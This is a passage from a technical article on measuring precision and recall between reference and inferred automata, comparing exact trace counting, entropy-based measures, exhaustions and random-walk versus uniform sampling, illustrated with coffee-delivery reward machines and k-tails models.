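G's recall is always 1 and so is S's precision, because L(S) ⊂ L(R) ⊂ L(G). The other ratios depend on length:

| Length exactly | R accepts | G accepts | S accepts | G's precision | G's specificity | S's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 19 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 131 | 211 | 99 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
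| 6 | 473 | 665 | 352 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 52,905 | 58,025 | 41,338 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 3,475,250,065 | 3,485,735,825 | 3,218,870,105 | 0.997 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

G's precision rises towards 1 as traces get longer. Subtracting R's formula from G's gives n·2ⁿ⁻¹ false positives, and for long traces this number little more than doubles with each extra label. The number of correct deliveries roughly triples, because R still accepts whichever of the three labels follows a delivery.

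G's precision rises with length because, when all traces count equally, almost every long trace contains a c with an o somewhere after it. At length 20, R accepts 99.7% of all traces, so a machine that accepted everything would also have a precision of 0.997. The rise therefore does not mean that G's fault matters less in longer episodes. G's specificity falls with length. R rejects 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹ traces of length n and G rejects only 2ⁿ of them, so the specificity is 2/(n + 2), which tends to 0. At length 10, G rewards five out of six of the traces that should get no reward.

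S's recall falls and then recovers as traces get longer. At length two the only correct delivery is c o, which S accepts. At length three S wrongly rejects c n o, the first delivery with a detour. The false negatives number 1, 7, 32, 121 and 411 at lengths three to seven. Up to length six they grow proportionally faster than the correct deliveries, so recall falls to 0.744. Recall then rises because a long trace gives the agent many chances to go straight from the coffee machine to the office, and a single direct trip satisfies S for the rest of the trace. In the long run, each extra label multiplies the false negatives by about 2.62 and the correct deliveries by 3.

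The ratios up to length n follow the same curves but lag behind them, because they also include the shorter traces. Up to length ten, G's precision is 0.89 instead of 0.91. S's recall is lowest, at 0.746, for traces up to length seven.

### How length changed the scores of inferred models

Clun and colleagues applied exact counting to 41 reference models, pairing each with two inferred models, one from k-tails and one from the state-merging tool MINT. The calculation finished within two days for 61 of the 82 pairs. The product of two models can have as many states as their state counts multiplied together, so the other 21 pairs probably include many of the largest models, and the results may not hold for those.

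For 20 pairs, precision covered the whole range from 0 to 1 as the length bound varied, and recall did so for 54 pairs. For those 54, an analyst who reported a single recall value could have made it perfect or very low by choosing the bound. As the bound grew, precision tended to zero for 45 pairs and recall tended to zero for 55.

Both coffee curves tend to 1, in contrast to these zeros, because R, G and S all keep accepting once they have accepted, so all three end up accepting long traces. Many models of software have no accepting state that a trace can never leave, and a trace has to stay correct to its last event. The models that k-tails inferred from the three coffee deliveries are closer to these software models, because a correct trace there ends at the delivery.

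A correct trace of this kind can contain any mixture of o's and n's before the coffee, and any mixture of c's and n's between the coffee and the final o. There are two choices at almost every step, which gives (n − 1)·2ⁿ⁻² correct traces of length n. With k = 1, the inferred model is `n*cn*o`. Only the position of the c can vary, so the model accepts n − 1 traces of length n. With k = 0, the model is `{c,n}*o`, which accepts 2ⁿ⁻¹ traces of length n. Only one of these is wrong, the trace with no c.

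| Length exactly | Correct traces | Recall, k = 1 | Recall, k = 0 | Precision, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2,304 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.998 |

Both recalls start at 1 and tend to zero as traces get longer. With k = 1, recall halves with every extra label, because the model allows one choice where the correct machine allows two. A model that is missing one loop can therefore be right on short traces and still lose nearly all its recall on long ones. If the two models swap roles, the same figures become precisions, so a single unwanted loop can make precision tend to zero. The study's many zeros for recall fit the earlier software experiments, which found that miners mostly under-generalise, but its 45 zeros for precision show that many of the models also had extra behaviour that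 multiplied with length.

A limit of zero is little help in judging how good a model is. The two k-tails models have the same limit for recall, yet at length ten one of them accepts 57 times as many correct deliveries as the other. Parker and colleagues observe that, for languages with more than one label, a limiting ratio of this kind is 0 or 1 "most" of the time. If one count grows even slightly faster than the other, the ratio between them shrinks towards zero, so some researchers compare the growth rates directly.

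Precision sometimes has no limit as trace length grows. Suppose, as in an example from Parker and colleagues, that H accepts every trace over two labels but R accepts only those of even length. H's precision at exact length n is then 1 for even n and 0 for odd n. Counting all traces up to length n does not produce a limit either, because about half of them have length n. Precision then approaches 2/3 for even n and 1/3 for odd n.

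Parker and colleagues prove that such swings cannot occur at exact lengths if the relevant automata have no periodic loops, such as a loop that returns only after an even number of steps. The coffee products satisfy this condition because every reachable state has a transition back to itself. For the remaining cases, Parker and colleagues average the values for all bounds up to n and prove that this average always converges as n grows. Their proof is for the Jaccard distance, which is (|FP| + |FN|) / (|TP| + |FP| + |FN|). For a model like G, with no false negatives, that distance equals 1 minus precision, and for S it equals 1 minus recall. For a model with both kinds of error, the distance combines them and doesn't show which is larger.

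### Choosing the longest length to count

If limits are so uninformative, the analyst has to choose a finite bound on trace length. The minimum is the sum of the two DFAs' state counts minus 2. Bordais and Neider prove that two DFAs with different languages must disagree on some trace no longer than this, and no smaller bound works for every pair. R and S have three states each, so the minimum is 4, and they already disagree on the three-event trace c n o. A bound chosen without regard to the models can miss every error, as Parker and colleagues show by adding to a language one string just longer than the bound.

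Reaching the minimum guarantees only that some error shows up in the counts. S's recall is still falling at length four.

Bordais and Neider use the theorem for learning, where no reference model is available. They look for a DFA that accepts the fewest traces of up to 2m − 2 labels, where m is the largest number of states allowed, and show that such a DFA also has a minimal language. This count is easier to search over than the relation between sets that defines a minimal language, because a learner can use binary search, with a SAT solver checking whether any candidate accepts at most a given number of traces. That decision problem is NP-complete. In their experiments, minimising the count directly did worse than the best existing method. Using a quicker heuristic to find a DFA with a low count, then giving that DFA to the existing method as a starting point, was more promising.

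### Whether every trace should count the same

Exact counting gives each trace within the bound the same weight. Clun and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a language is only a set of traces, with no intrinsic probability distribution. R defines which traces are correct but not how often they occur. On this view, weighting some traces more heavily than others, as random-walk sampling does, adds an assumption that neither model contains.

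R and H supply no probabilities, as argued, but equal weights still rest on assumptions, which the coffee task illustrates.

With three labels, the number of possible traces triples with each unit of length. Of the 88,573 traces of at most ten labels, two thirds have exactly ten, and only 364, or 0.4%, have five or fewer. With 20 labels, about 95% of the traces within any length bound have the maximum length. Precision "up to length n" therefore mostly reflects the traces of length n, even if most real runs are short.

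G's precision for lengths one to ten is 0.89 when every trace has equal weight, but 0.58 when every length has equal weight and that weight is split equally among the traces of that length. The second scheme is just as even-handed as the first, and there is no basis in either language for preferring one figure.

The choice of labels also affects the result. Suppose the recorder notes the direction of each uneventful step, so that four labels replace n. R and G still ignore such steps and make the same mistakes, but G's precision drops from 0.62 to 0.33 at length five and from 0.91 to 0.61 at length ten. This is because there are now more traces with many uneventful steps, and every trace has equal weight. A developer who splits one logging event into several can change a model's score in the same way without changing what the model gets right.

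Long traces also dominate when a learner uses the count as its objective. A learner that minimises the number of accepted traces up to a given length mostly reduces the number of the longest ones, and may accept an extra short trace to do so.

Equal weighting still has a practical advantage over sampling because two analysts who agree on the labels and the bound get identical figures, with no sampling error and no random generator to configure. The figures describe sets of traces, and they are more useful when the analyst reports the whole curve or picks a length that matters in practice. The delivery run that Parac and colleagues describe has five labels. For an agent whose episodes are about that long, G's precision of 0.62 at length five is a better guide than its limit of 1, though it still gives an aimless five-step walk the same weight as a direct delivery.

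## Comparing infinite languages by their growth rates

Exact counting requires the analyst to choose a trace length. Comparing growth rates avoids that choice because it covers both languages in full. The comparison starts from how quickly the number of accepted traces grows with trace length.

### Topological entropy

If a language L contains aₙ traces of exactly n labels, its topological entropy is the value that (log₂ aₙ)/n approaches as n grows. An entropy of 1 means that, in the long run, each extra label doubles the number of traces, and an entropy of log₂ 3 (about 1.585) means that each extra label triples it. If the ratio never converges, for instance because the language has no traces of even length, the definition uses the upper limit, which is the highest value that the ratio keeps coming close to. Parker and colleagues prove that this is the right choice for regular languages.

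The growth rate is also the largest eigenvalue of the automaton's transition matrix, whose powers count the traces of each length. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which multiplying some non-zero vector by the matrix gives the same result as multiplying it by λ. As traces get longer, the largest eigenvalue dominates their count. The matrix must leave out any state from which no trace can reach acceptance, since such a state would add growth of its own. R's matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 2, 2 and 3. The largest, 3, is the base of the leading term in R's formula, 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ − n·2ⁿ⁻¹.

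G and S also have a growth rate of 3, and so does a machine that accepts everything. Dividing one growth rate by another would give all of them perfect precision and recall.

Measuring how quickly the number of errors grows with trace length can avoid this problem. The entropy distance that Parker and colleagues study divides the entropy of the traces on which two models disagree by the entropy of the traces that at least one of them accepts. In the long run, G's errors double with each extra label and S's multiply by 2.62, so G's distance from R is 0.63 and S's is 0.88. But this distance doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, and it doesn't count errors whose number grows slowly. For example, the k-tails model with k = 0 wrongly accepts one trace of every length, and this infinite set of errors has zero entropy.

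### A transition back to the start

*Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ratio but changes what it compares. It requires any measure of a language's size to be zero for the empty language and strictly monotone, meaning that adding even one trace to the language must increase the measure. Adding a wrong trace to a model then lowers its precision, provided the model accepts something correct, and adding a correct trace raises its recall. Earlier requirements allowed ties between a model and a more permissive one, so, as Polyvyanyy and colleagues point out, a useless measure could satisfy them by giving zero to the model that accepts everything and the same positive constant to every other model.

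Plain entropy is not strictly monotone. Polyvyanyy and colleagues show this with two automata that both have an entropy of 1.0, although one accepts strictly more than the other. A machine that accepts every trace over two labels has the same entropy as one that accepts only those of odd length, because the second accepts just as many traces as the first at every odd length.

Their repair adds a transition from every accepting state back to the start state, under a new label, #, that appears nowhere else. The altered automaton accepts any series of accepted traces with # between them, such as c o # c n o. In their odd-length machine, two labels lead from the start to the accepting state and three now lead back, so the largest eigenvalue is √(2 × 3), or 2.449, and the entropy, which is its base-two logarithm, is 1.2925. Their machine that accepts everything now has three labels looping on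 a single state, so its eigenvalue is 3 and its entropy is 1.585.

Write λ(L) for the largest eigenvalue after this change. The measures are then:

- precision = λ(L(R) ∩ L(H)) / λ(L(H));
- recall = λ(L(R) ∩ L(H)) / λ(L(R)).

To compute these measures, a program makes both automata deterministic, builds their product, adds the # transitions to all three machines and finds an eigenvalue for each. In tests on fifteen real event logs, this usually took less than ten minutes, though a log that needed 105,387 states took 161 minutes. *Entropia* (Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2020) provides a command-line tool for this family of measures.

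### Why one more trace always raises the eigenvalue

The altered automaton can repeat any accepted trace without limit, so even a single extra trace affects the growth rate. Suppose that the number of sequences of length n grows like λⁿ. A long sequence begins with some accepted trace t followed by #, which takes up |t| + 1 labels, where |t| is the length of t. The rest of the sequence has n − |t| − 1 labels. Adding up the possibilities for t and dividing by λⁿ gives

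Σ 1/λ^(|t| + 1) = 1,

where the sum runs over all accepted traces. If the model accepts one more trace, the sum gains a positive term and exceeds 1 at the old value of λ. Every term shrinks as λ rises, so the new solution must be larger.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues give a less secure argument. They compare the two languages at increasing lengths and assume that a strict inequality at every length remains strict in the limit, but the difference can vanish there, as it does between R and G before the repair. Their conclusion is correct, though, because it follows from a theorem about irreducible languages, in which some connecting sequence always joins two members into a third. *On the entropy of regular languages* (Scarabotti, Machì and Ceccherini-Silberstein, 2003) gives a new proof that forbidding any word or fragment of an irreducible regular language strictly lowers its entropy. The altered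 languages are irreducible because # joins any two members. If V accepts a trace w that U rejects, the fragment # w # occurs in the altered V but never in the altered U, so the altered U must have lower entropy.

In the equation, a trace of m labels contributes 1/λ^(m + 1) to the total, so a short trace counts for more than a long one. For R, traces of up to nine labels supply about half of the total. The method therefore replaces the analyst's choice of length with a weighting that depends on the language.

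### Scores for the coffee machines

The repair changes one entry in R's matrix:

| | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from 0** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **from 1** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **from 2** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The eigenvalues are the solutions of (λ − 2)²(λ − 3) = 1, and the largest is about 3.466. For G the equation is (λ − 2)(λ − 3) = 1, which gives 3.618, and for S the largest eigenvalue is 2 + √2, or 3.414. Three other machines help to show the scale:

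| Machine | Its eigenvalue | Eigenvalue of traces shared with R | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3.618 | 3.466 | 0.958 | 1 |
| S | 3.414 | 3.414 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Accepts everything | 4 | 3.466 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Accepts only c o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.289 |
| Accepts after two visits to the coffee machine | 3.466 | 3.414 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

The order is right wherever one language contains another. The machine that accepts everything has lower precision than G, and the machine that accepts only c o has lower recall than S.

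The values themselves are a poor guide to how wrong a machine is. A machine that pays the agent whatever it does has a precision of 0.866. The machine that pays for a second coffee and ignores the office scores 0.985 on both measures, so its precision is higher than G's. Strict monotonicity does not rule this out, because neither machine's language contains the other's. The scores are high because all these machines, except the one that accepts only c o, keep accepting once they have accepted. That alone puts their eigenvalues above 3. The eigenvalue of a machine with three labels cannot exceed 4, so the ratio between any two of them is more than 3/4.

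Comparing G's precision with S's recall is no more reliable. The eigenvalue ratio gives S the higher score, but exact counting at length ten favours G, with a precision of 0.91 against S's recall of 0.78. The ratio penalises G more because G's errors begin with the one-label trace o, while S makes no error on traces shorter than three labels.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between two scores has no particular meaning and that nobody has established which values indicate a precise model. In one of their examples, a log contains three distinct traces, a b c, a b c d and a b c e. The model accepts only the first, a third of the distinct traces, but its recall is 0.789. They calculate scores by dividing eigenvalues. Dividing entropies would be just as monotone, but would give G a precision of 0.967 instead of 0.958.

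The number of labels also affects the scale. If four direction labels replace n, every eigenvalue in R and G rises by 3 and G's precision rises to 0.977, whereas the same change lowered G's precision under exact counting. Precision can be very low when there are many labels. For one real log in the 2020 study, the model's eigenvalue is 390 and its precision is 0.004.

### Models whose traces end at acceptance

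The ratio is more informative for machines that do not go on accepting everything. In the k-tails example, a correct trace ends at the first delivery, and exact counting gave every model a recall that tends to zero as traces get longer. The altered automaton for these correct traces has an eigenvalue of 2.618, and the four models now receive different scores:

| k | Eigenvalue of correct traces accepted | Recall | Precision |
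|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.325 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.755 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.618 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.353 | 0.52 | 1 |

Recall falls as k rises, as it should, because each model accepts fewer correct traces than the one before. The repair therefore distinguishes between models that all have a limit of zero. However, the model with k = 3 still has a recall of 0.52, although it accepts only three of infinitely many traces.

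Polyvyanyy and colleagues also apply the ratio to pairs of software models. They took published specifications of a socket interface, which programs use for network connections, and of part of Hibernate, a database library, then generated logs of different sizes from each and inferred models from the logs. Every inferred model had a precision of exactly 1. Because the ratio is strictly monotonic, it can equal 1 only if the model accepts no wrong traces, so all the errors in this experiment were false negatives. The experiment covers only two specifications and one inference algorithm.

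### Traces that match in part

Exact matching treats two traces that differ by one event as completely different. Kalenkova and Polyvyanyy, in *A Spectrum of Entropy-Based Precision and Recall Measurements*, give the example of a bank's loan process. The model allows two traces: submit, approve, validate, notify; and submit, cancel, notify. The log contains only submit, approve, notify. No trace appears in both, so precision and recall are zero, although the logged trace differs from the model's first trace only by the missing validate step.

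*Conformance checking of partially matching processes* (Polyvyanyy and Kalenkova, 2021) extends the measure to partial matches by adding to each language every trace that results from skipping events, then comparing the enlarged languages. In the loan example, recall rises to 1 and precision to 0.785. Because a recall of 1 does not show that the validation step is missing, the spectrum of measures limits the number of skips, and the analyst can set a different limit for each language. With one skip allowed in both, recall is 0.793 and precision is 0.670.

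Skips are useful when a recorder drops or adds events at random, but they can also hide a real fault. Any trace containing an o is a correct coffee-delivery trace with one c skipped. Allowing a single skip in R's traces therefore gives G a precision of 1, even though G's only fault is that it permits payment without coffee.

The enlarged languages also take a lot of computation to process, because skipping makes an automaton nondeterministic and making it deterministic again can multiply its states. With up to ten skips, Kalenkova and Polyvyanyy obtained results for all nine real logs they tried, although one needed more than 11 million states. With unlimited skips, four of the nine exceeded the available 128 gigabytes of memory. Their recall values for a log called WABO 5 also look wrong. Recall is 1.000 with no skips, 0.386 with two on each side, and 1.000 again with five. If a model accepts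 every trace in the log, it must also accept every shortened trace when both sides allow the same number of skips. Rounding could hide a few rejected traces, but a numerical failure in the eigenvalue calculation seems more likely.

### Models that give probabilities

Counting each distinct trace once ignores how often it occurs. *Stochastic-Aware Conformance Checking* (Leemans and Polyvyanyy, 2020) compares two hospital logs of 1,000 cases each. In one, 999 patients have an x-ray before treatment and one has an MRI scan. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Both logs contain the same two distinct traces, so a measure based only on languages gives them the same score.

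One method uses stochastic automata, which attach a probability to every transition and to stopping in each state. It measures the size of a language by its Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a trace drawn at random. Unlike topological entropy, which is a growth rate, Shannon entropy depends on these probabilities. To find what a log and a model share, the method runs the two automata side by side and keeps only the steps that both allow. For recall, it takes the probabilities of those steps from the log and divides the entropy of the result by the entropy of the log. For precision, it takes the probabilities from the model and divides by the model's entropy. When it removes a step, it adds that step's probability to the probability of stopping.

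This measure accounts for the frequency of a missing trace, but not for a wrong frequency on a trace that both sides allow. It gives the two hospital logs perfect scores against each other because each step is possible in both, so the method removes nothing and the entropies in the numerator and denominator of each ratio are equal. Leemans and Polyvyanyy (2023), in *Stochastic-aware precision and recall measures for conformance checking in process mining*, acknowledge this weakness and add a second pair of measures, called gain. A trace with probability p contributes −p log₂ p bits to the entropy. For each shared trace, gain takes the smaller of the log's and the model's contributions. It then divides the total by the log's entropy for recall, or by the model's entropy for precision. With gain, the hospital logs score about 0.25 instead of 1.

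Leemans and Polyvyanyy also state that a gain of 1 guarantees identical probabilities, but the formula does not support this. Suppose three traces have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in a log, and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in a model. Probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 each contribute half a bit, so precision and recall are both 1 even though the distributions differ. Gain is also not monotonic, since moving a model's probabilities closer to the log's can lower its score. The earlier measure keeps the monotonicity properties in the 2023 paper, so a user has to choose between monotonicity and the strength of gain.

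A related measure, entropic relevance, is the average number of bits needed to encode a trace from the log using the model's probabilities. *DIFF-ERO* (2026) uses it in a loss function for training neural networks on process data. Entropic relevance combines the effects of precision and recall in one number, so it cannot show whether a model has low precision or low recall.

### Filling an infinite language with finite sets

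Another approach keeps the ordinary ratios and takes a limit. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, study programs that produce an endless stream of strings, some of them wrong. They define precision and recall using exhaustions. An exhaustion of a language is a sequence of finite sets, each containing the one before, that together include every string in the language.

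Let H₁, H₂, … be an exhaustion of H. For each n, the share of Hₙ that R accepts is an ordinary fraction. Lower precision is the lower limit of these fractions as n grows, and upper precision is their upper limit. Recall is defined the same way, using an exhaustion R₁, R₂, … of R and the share of Rₙ that H accepts. Strauss and colleagues first compare Rₙ with Hₙ directly, but this version could count a correct string as wrong merely because it had not yet entered Rₙ. Taking the most favourable exhaustion of R removes that problem, and they prove that the result equals the simpler definition above.

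These definitions give values even when precision has no single limit. For example, if H accepts every trace over two labels and R accepts only those of even length, precision up to length n alternates between values near 1/3 and 2/3 as n grows. If each Hₙ contains all traces of up to n labels, lower precision is 1/3 and upper precision is 2/3. Strauss and colleagues also define tail precision, which considers only the strings added at each stage. In this example, its lower value is 0 and its upper value is 1, because each stage adds either only wrong traces or only correct ones.

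Exhaustions do not restore strict monotonicity. If each set contains all the traces up to some length, both G and the machine that accepts everything have a precision of 1. This suits the setting of Strauss and colleagues, who aim to keep errors rare. For instance, a program that produces a wrong string only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many errors but has a precision of 1. Strauss and colleagues prove that tolerating errors at a vanishing rate can strictly increase recall when the program sees examples from only a small part of the correct language.

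The values also depend on the order in which the sets grow. G accepts infinitely many correct deliveries and infinitely many wrong traces, so its precision is 1/2 if the sets add one of each in turn, and 1/3 if they add two wrong traces for every correct one. A program that produces strings one after another gives them an order, but an automaton does not, so the analyst has to choose one. Listing traces by length gives the same limits as the ratios from exact counting.

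## Estimating precision and recall by sampling traces

Many published precision and recall figures for software models come from random samples of traces. Sampling needs no product automaton or eigenvalues, and it works even if R is a program that can only check one trace at a time. But the result depends on which traces the sampling method is more likely to pick.

### Walking through one model and testing with the other

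Lo and Khoo (2006), in *Towards Better Quality Specification Miners*, proposed the most popular version, which they call trace similarity. To estimate precision, a program walks through H from its start state, choosing outgoing transitions at random and recording their labels, until the walk ends in an accepting state. The recorded labels form a trace that H accepts. After many walks, the program calculates the fraction of these traces that R accepts. To estimate recall, it walks through R instead and calculates the fraction of traces that H accepts.

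In Lo and Khoo's models, every transition has a probability and every trace finishes at an end state, so the model determines when a walk stops. Most later studies use plain DFAs, which have no probabilities. They usually make the outgoing transitions equally likely and set a stopping probability, the chance that a walk ends each time it visits an accepting state.

Lo and Khoo tested a miner called sk-strings, a variant of k-tails that compares only the most probable continuations of two states. Their reference model, which other researchers had mined earlier, described a protocol for the X11 windowing system. The inferred model accepted every trace from the reference model, so its recall was 100%. Its precision was only 66.6%, the share of its traces that the reference model accepted.

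In the reference model, where letters stand for program calls, B must be followed by one E and then the end of the trace, while A can be followed by longer sequences of D and E. Sk-strings merged the states after A and B, so the inferred model also accepts wrong traces such as B D E.

To find the cause, Lo and Khoo first removed two transitions that made the reference model nondeterministic. Precision fell to 61.0%, so nondeterminism alone was not the problem. When they also gave every transition a unique label, sk-strings recovered the model exactly. Repeated labels make different states look alike when a miner compares their continuations. Lo and Khoo concluded that sk-strings tends to over-generalise.

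The 66.6% also depends on the probabilities that sk-strings learned. These make a walk very likely to stop as soon as it can, before it takes many steps that could make the trace incorrect. If every available step, including stopping, were equally likely, only about 23% of the inferred model's traces would be correct, although its language would be the same.

On randomly generated reference models, the average precision of sk-strings fell from 29% with 10 states to 0.6% with 20 states, while recall stayed above 99%. The Java studies found the opposite, high precision and low recall. One likely reason is that Lo and Khoo trained the miner on walks through the reference model, which they generated until the walks had taken every transition at least ten times. The training traces therefore contained nearly all the behaviour that the recall test covered, whereas real applications use a library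 in only a few ways.

### How the stopping probability changes the score

The over-general coffee machine G shows how much the stopping probability matters. Suppose a walk through G takes c, o and n with equal probability and, whenever it is in G's accepting state, stops with probability p and continues with probability s = 1 − p.

The walk cannot stop before it reaches the office, and there are two cases:

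- With probability 1/2, the first c comes before the first o. The first o then completes a correct delivery, and R accepts the trace whatever follows.
- With probability 1/2, the first o comes before any c. The trace is now a false positive, and it becomes correct only if the walk goes on to visit the coffee machine and then the office again.

Let x be the probability that the walk in the second case reaches a c before it stops. At each step it continues with probability s, and then it either picks c, with probability 1/3, or is back where it was. So x = s(1/3 + 2x/3), which gives x = s/(3 − 2s). The probability of then reaching an o is the same, so the precision of G is

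1/2 + 1/2 · (s/(3 − 2s))².

The same method gives the recall of S, using walks through R, and the precision of a machine that accepts everything:

| Stopping probability | Mean length of traces from G | G's precision | S's recall | Precision of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All three scores rise as p falls, because the walks get longer. The mean trace length alone is not enough to predict the score. When p is 0.1, the traces from G have 12 labels on average, and exact counting at length 12 gives a precision of 0.95. The walk gives 0.78, mainly because its trace lengths vary so much, with about a third of the traces having six labels or fewer.

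In an example from Clun and colleagues, exact precision hardly depends on trace length, but the sampled score still does. They used MINT to infer a model from 100 traces of a reference model called Signature. At every length of two or more, exactly one in five of the traces the inferred model accepts is correct. The empty trace is also correct. With p = 1, every walk stops at once and produces the empty trace, so the estimated precision is 1. As p falls, the estimate drops towards 0.2.

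They then measured the effect on the 82 pairs of models from their counting study, using at least 100,000 traces per estimate in most cases. The average trace had about 2 labels when p was 0.5, 11 when it was 0.1 and 49 when it was 0.02. The average changes in the scores were large:

| Change in stopping probability | Average change in precision | Average change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 19 points | 37 points |
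| 0.1 to 0.02 | 19 points | 15 points |
| 0.5 to 0.02 | 36 points | 52 points |

These are averages of absolute differences, so they do not show the direction of the change. In most cases the models were more accurate on short traces, which are more common when the stopping probability is high. All three values of p are reasonable, and two researchers who chose different values could reach very different conclusions about the same miner.

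The stopping probability has no effect if traces must end at acceptance. In the k-tails example, a correct trace ends at the first delivery, so a walk that gets there must stop. The model with k = 0 accepts such a trace if the first c comes before the first o, which happens half the time. The model with k = 1 accepts it only if the delivery also comes before a second c, which halves the probability again. Their recalls are therefore 0.5 and 0.25, while under exact counting both tend to zero. The walk produces moderate scores because its traces have only six labels on average.

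### Traces of equal length with unequal chances

Some bias remains even when we compare only traces of the same length. Once a walk through G has reached the office, it can stop before each further label. A trace that visits the office early has more of these possible stopping points, so it is less likely than a trace of the same length with a late first visit. When p is 0.5, the trace c c o is four times as likely as o c o. Among three-label traces from this walk, G's precision is 0.51, but exact counting gives 7/19, or 0.37.

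For G, this bias disappears as p approaches zero, because every state has the same number of outgoing labels. In other models it remains, because some states offer more choices than others. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* (Denise, Gaudel and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a small model with ten traces of three steps. One branch has a single continuation and the other has many, so a random walk produces one trace with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/32. Uniform sampling would give each trace a probability of 1/10.

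The number of labels each choice uses also matters. *Random Words in a (Weighted) Regular Language* (2017) considers traces that begin with `a` and continue with any series of blocks, each either `a a` or `b`. A walk that picks the two blocks equally often produces too many `a a` blocks. To make long traces of the same length equally likely, it would have to pick `b` about 62% of the time, because `b` leaves room for one more label in the rest of the trace.

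Clun and colleagues found a serious case of this bias in a model that 2-tails inferred for the Java class `StringTokenizer`. For traces longer than 20 labels, the model's exact recall is about 0.3. When they sorted random-walk traces by length, the estimated recall at the longer lengths settled near 0.8. Collecting more traces would not have corrected the error, because random-walk sampling was estimating a different quantity from exact recall.

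Precision and recall also come from different distributions, since one uses walks through H and the other uses walks through R. Clun and colleagues argue that the two figures therefore cannot be compared or, in general, combined. This affects rankings that use their harmonic mean, because the mean does not describe performance on any single population of traces.

### Giving every trace the same chance

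One remedy is to ignore both models when generating traces. To estimate H's precision at length n, a program can:

1. choose n labels independently, with every label equally likely;
2. discard the resulting trace if H rejects it;
3. otherwise count it as useful, and check whether R accepts it too;
4. repeat until there are enough useful traces, and report the share that R accepts.

For recall, R and H swap roles. Every trace of n labels is equally likely to appear, and discarding some traces leaves the rest equally likely. Clun and colleagues found that this method's results differed from those of exact counting by an average of only 0.44 points for precision and 0.22 for recall.

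The method becomes impractically slow for long traces because most models accept a smaller share of all possible label sequences as length increases. The k-tails model with k = 1 accepts only `n*cn*o`. At length 10, it accepts 9 of the 59,049 possible traces, so collecting 1,000 accepted traces would take about 6.6 million attempts. At length 20, it would take about 184 billion.

A better algorithm never generates a trace that it has to discard. Denise and colleagues describe it as a walk with adjusted probabilities. The program first works out how many ways there are to reach acceptance from each state in exactly m more labels. With no labels left, the number is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. For larger m, it is the sum of the numbers for m − 1 over all the transitions that leave the state. For G, with a as the state before any visit to the office and b as the state afterwards,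 the numbers are:

| Labels still to come | From a | From b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 19 | 27 |

The program then picks each label with probability proportional to the number of accepted completions that remain after it. For a three-label trace from G, the program starts in state a, which has 19 completions. Choosing o leads to b, which has 9 completions of two labels, so o has probability 9/19. Choosing c or n keeps the walk in a, which has 5 completions of two labels, so each has probability 5/19.

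Every accepted trace now has the same probability. For o c o it is 9/19 × 3/9 × 1/3 = 1/19, and for c c o it is 5/19 × 1/5 × 1 = 1/19. The share of sampled traces that R accepts will therefore approach 7/19, the exact precision at length three. To estimate precision up to length n, the program first picks a length with probability proportional to the number of accepted traces of that length.

The table holds one number per state for each length, and the program can reuse it for any number of traces. Like exact counting, the algorithm needs H to be deterministic. To estimate specificity, the program can swap R's accepting and non-accepting states and draw uniformly from the traces that R rejects. At length 20, R rejects only about one trace in 300, so finding them by trial and error would be slow.

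Exact counting is usually preferable if both models are available as DFAs. Uniform sampling is more useful if R is not a DFA, because estimating precision requires a table only for H, and R just has to accept or reject each trace.

Sampling also helps when a model is too large to build in full. Denise and colleagues consider systems of many components running in parallel, whose combined model can have more than 10³⁰ states. If the components are independent, they choose at random how many steps each one contributes, draw a uniform trace of that length from each, and randomly interleave the traces. For long traces, the result is almost uniform, and the computation needed depends on the size of the largest component rather than the whole system.

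*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) uses a compromise. It picks a length uniformly from a range, then draws a trace from a random walk restricted to traces of that length. This prevents short traces from dominating, and the algorithm handles traces of up to 500 labels. But traces of the same length are still not equally likely to be drawn. The walk treats stopping as one more option alongside the labels, so stopping has a probability of 1/4 in G's accepting state. At length three, this gives G a precision of 0.43 instead of 0.37.

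To generate wrong traces, Butoi and colleagues use random strings half of the time, and otherwise make small random edits to correct strings and keep the results that are wrong. Random strings alone are often so unlike correct ones that they are too easy to reject. The edited strings make a harder test, but specificity then depends on how they are edited.

### How many traces are enough

Once the generator is fixed, ordinary statistics gives the sampling error. Each useful trace is either correct or not, and the estimate is the share that is correct. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this share is likely to be from the true value for that generator. To be within ε of it with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

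N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent traces. Denise and colleagues use this formula to estimate how often random tests reveal a fault. At 99% confidence, an error of at most 5 points takes 1,060 traces, and an error of at most 1 point takes about 26,500. The size of the model does not appear in the formula.

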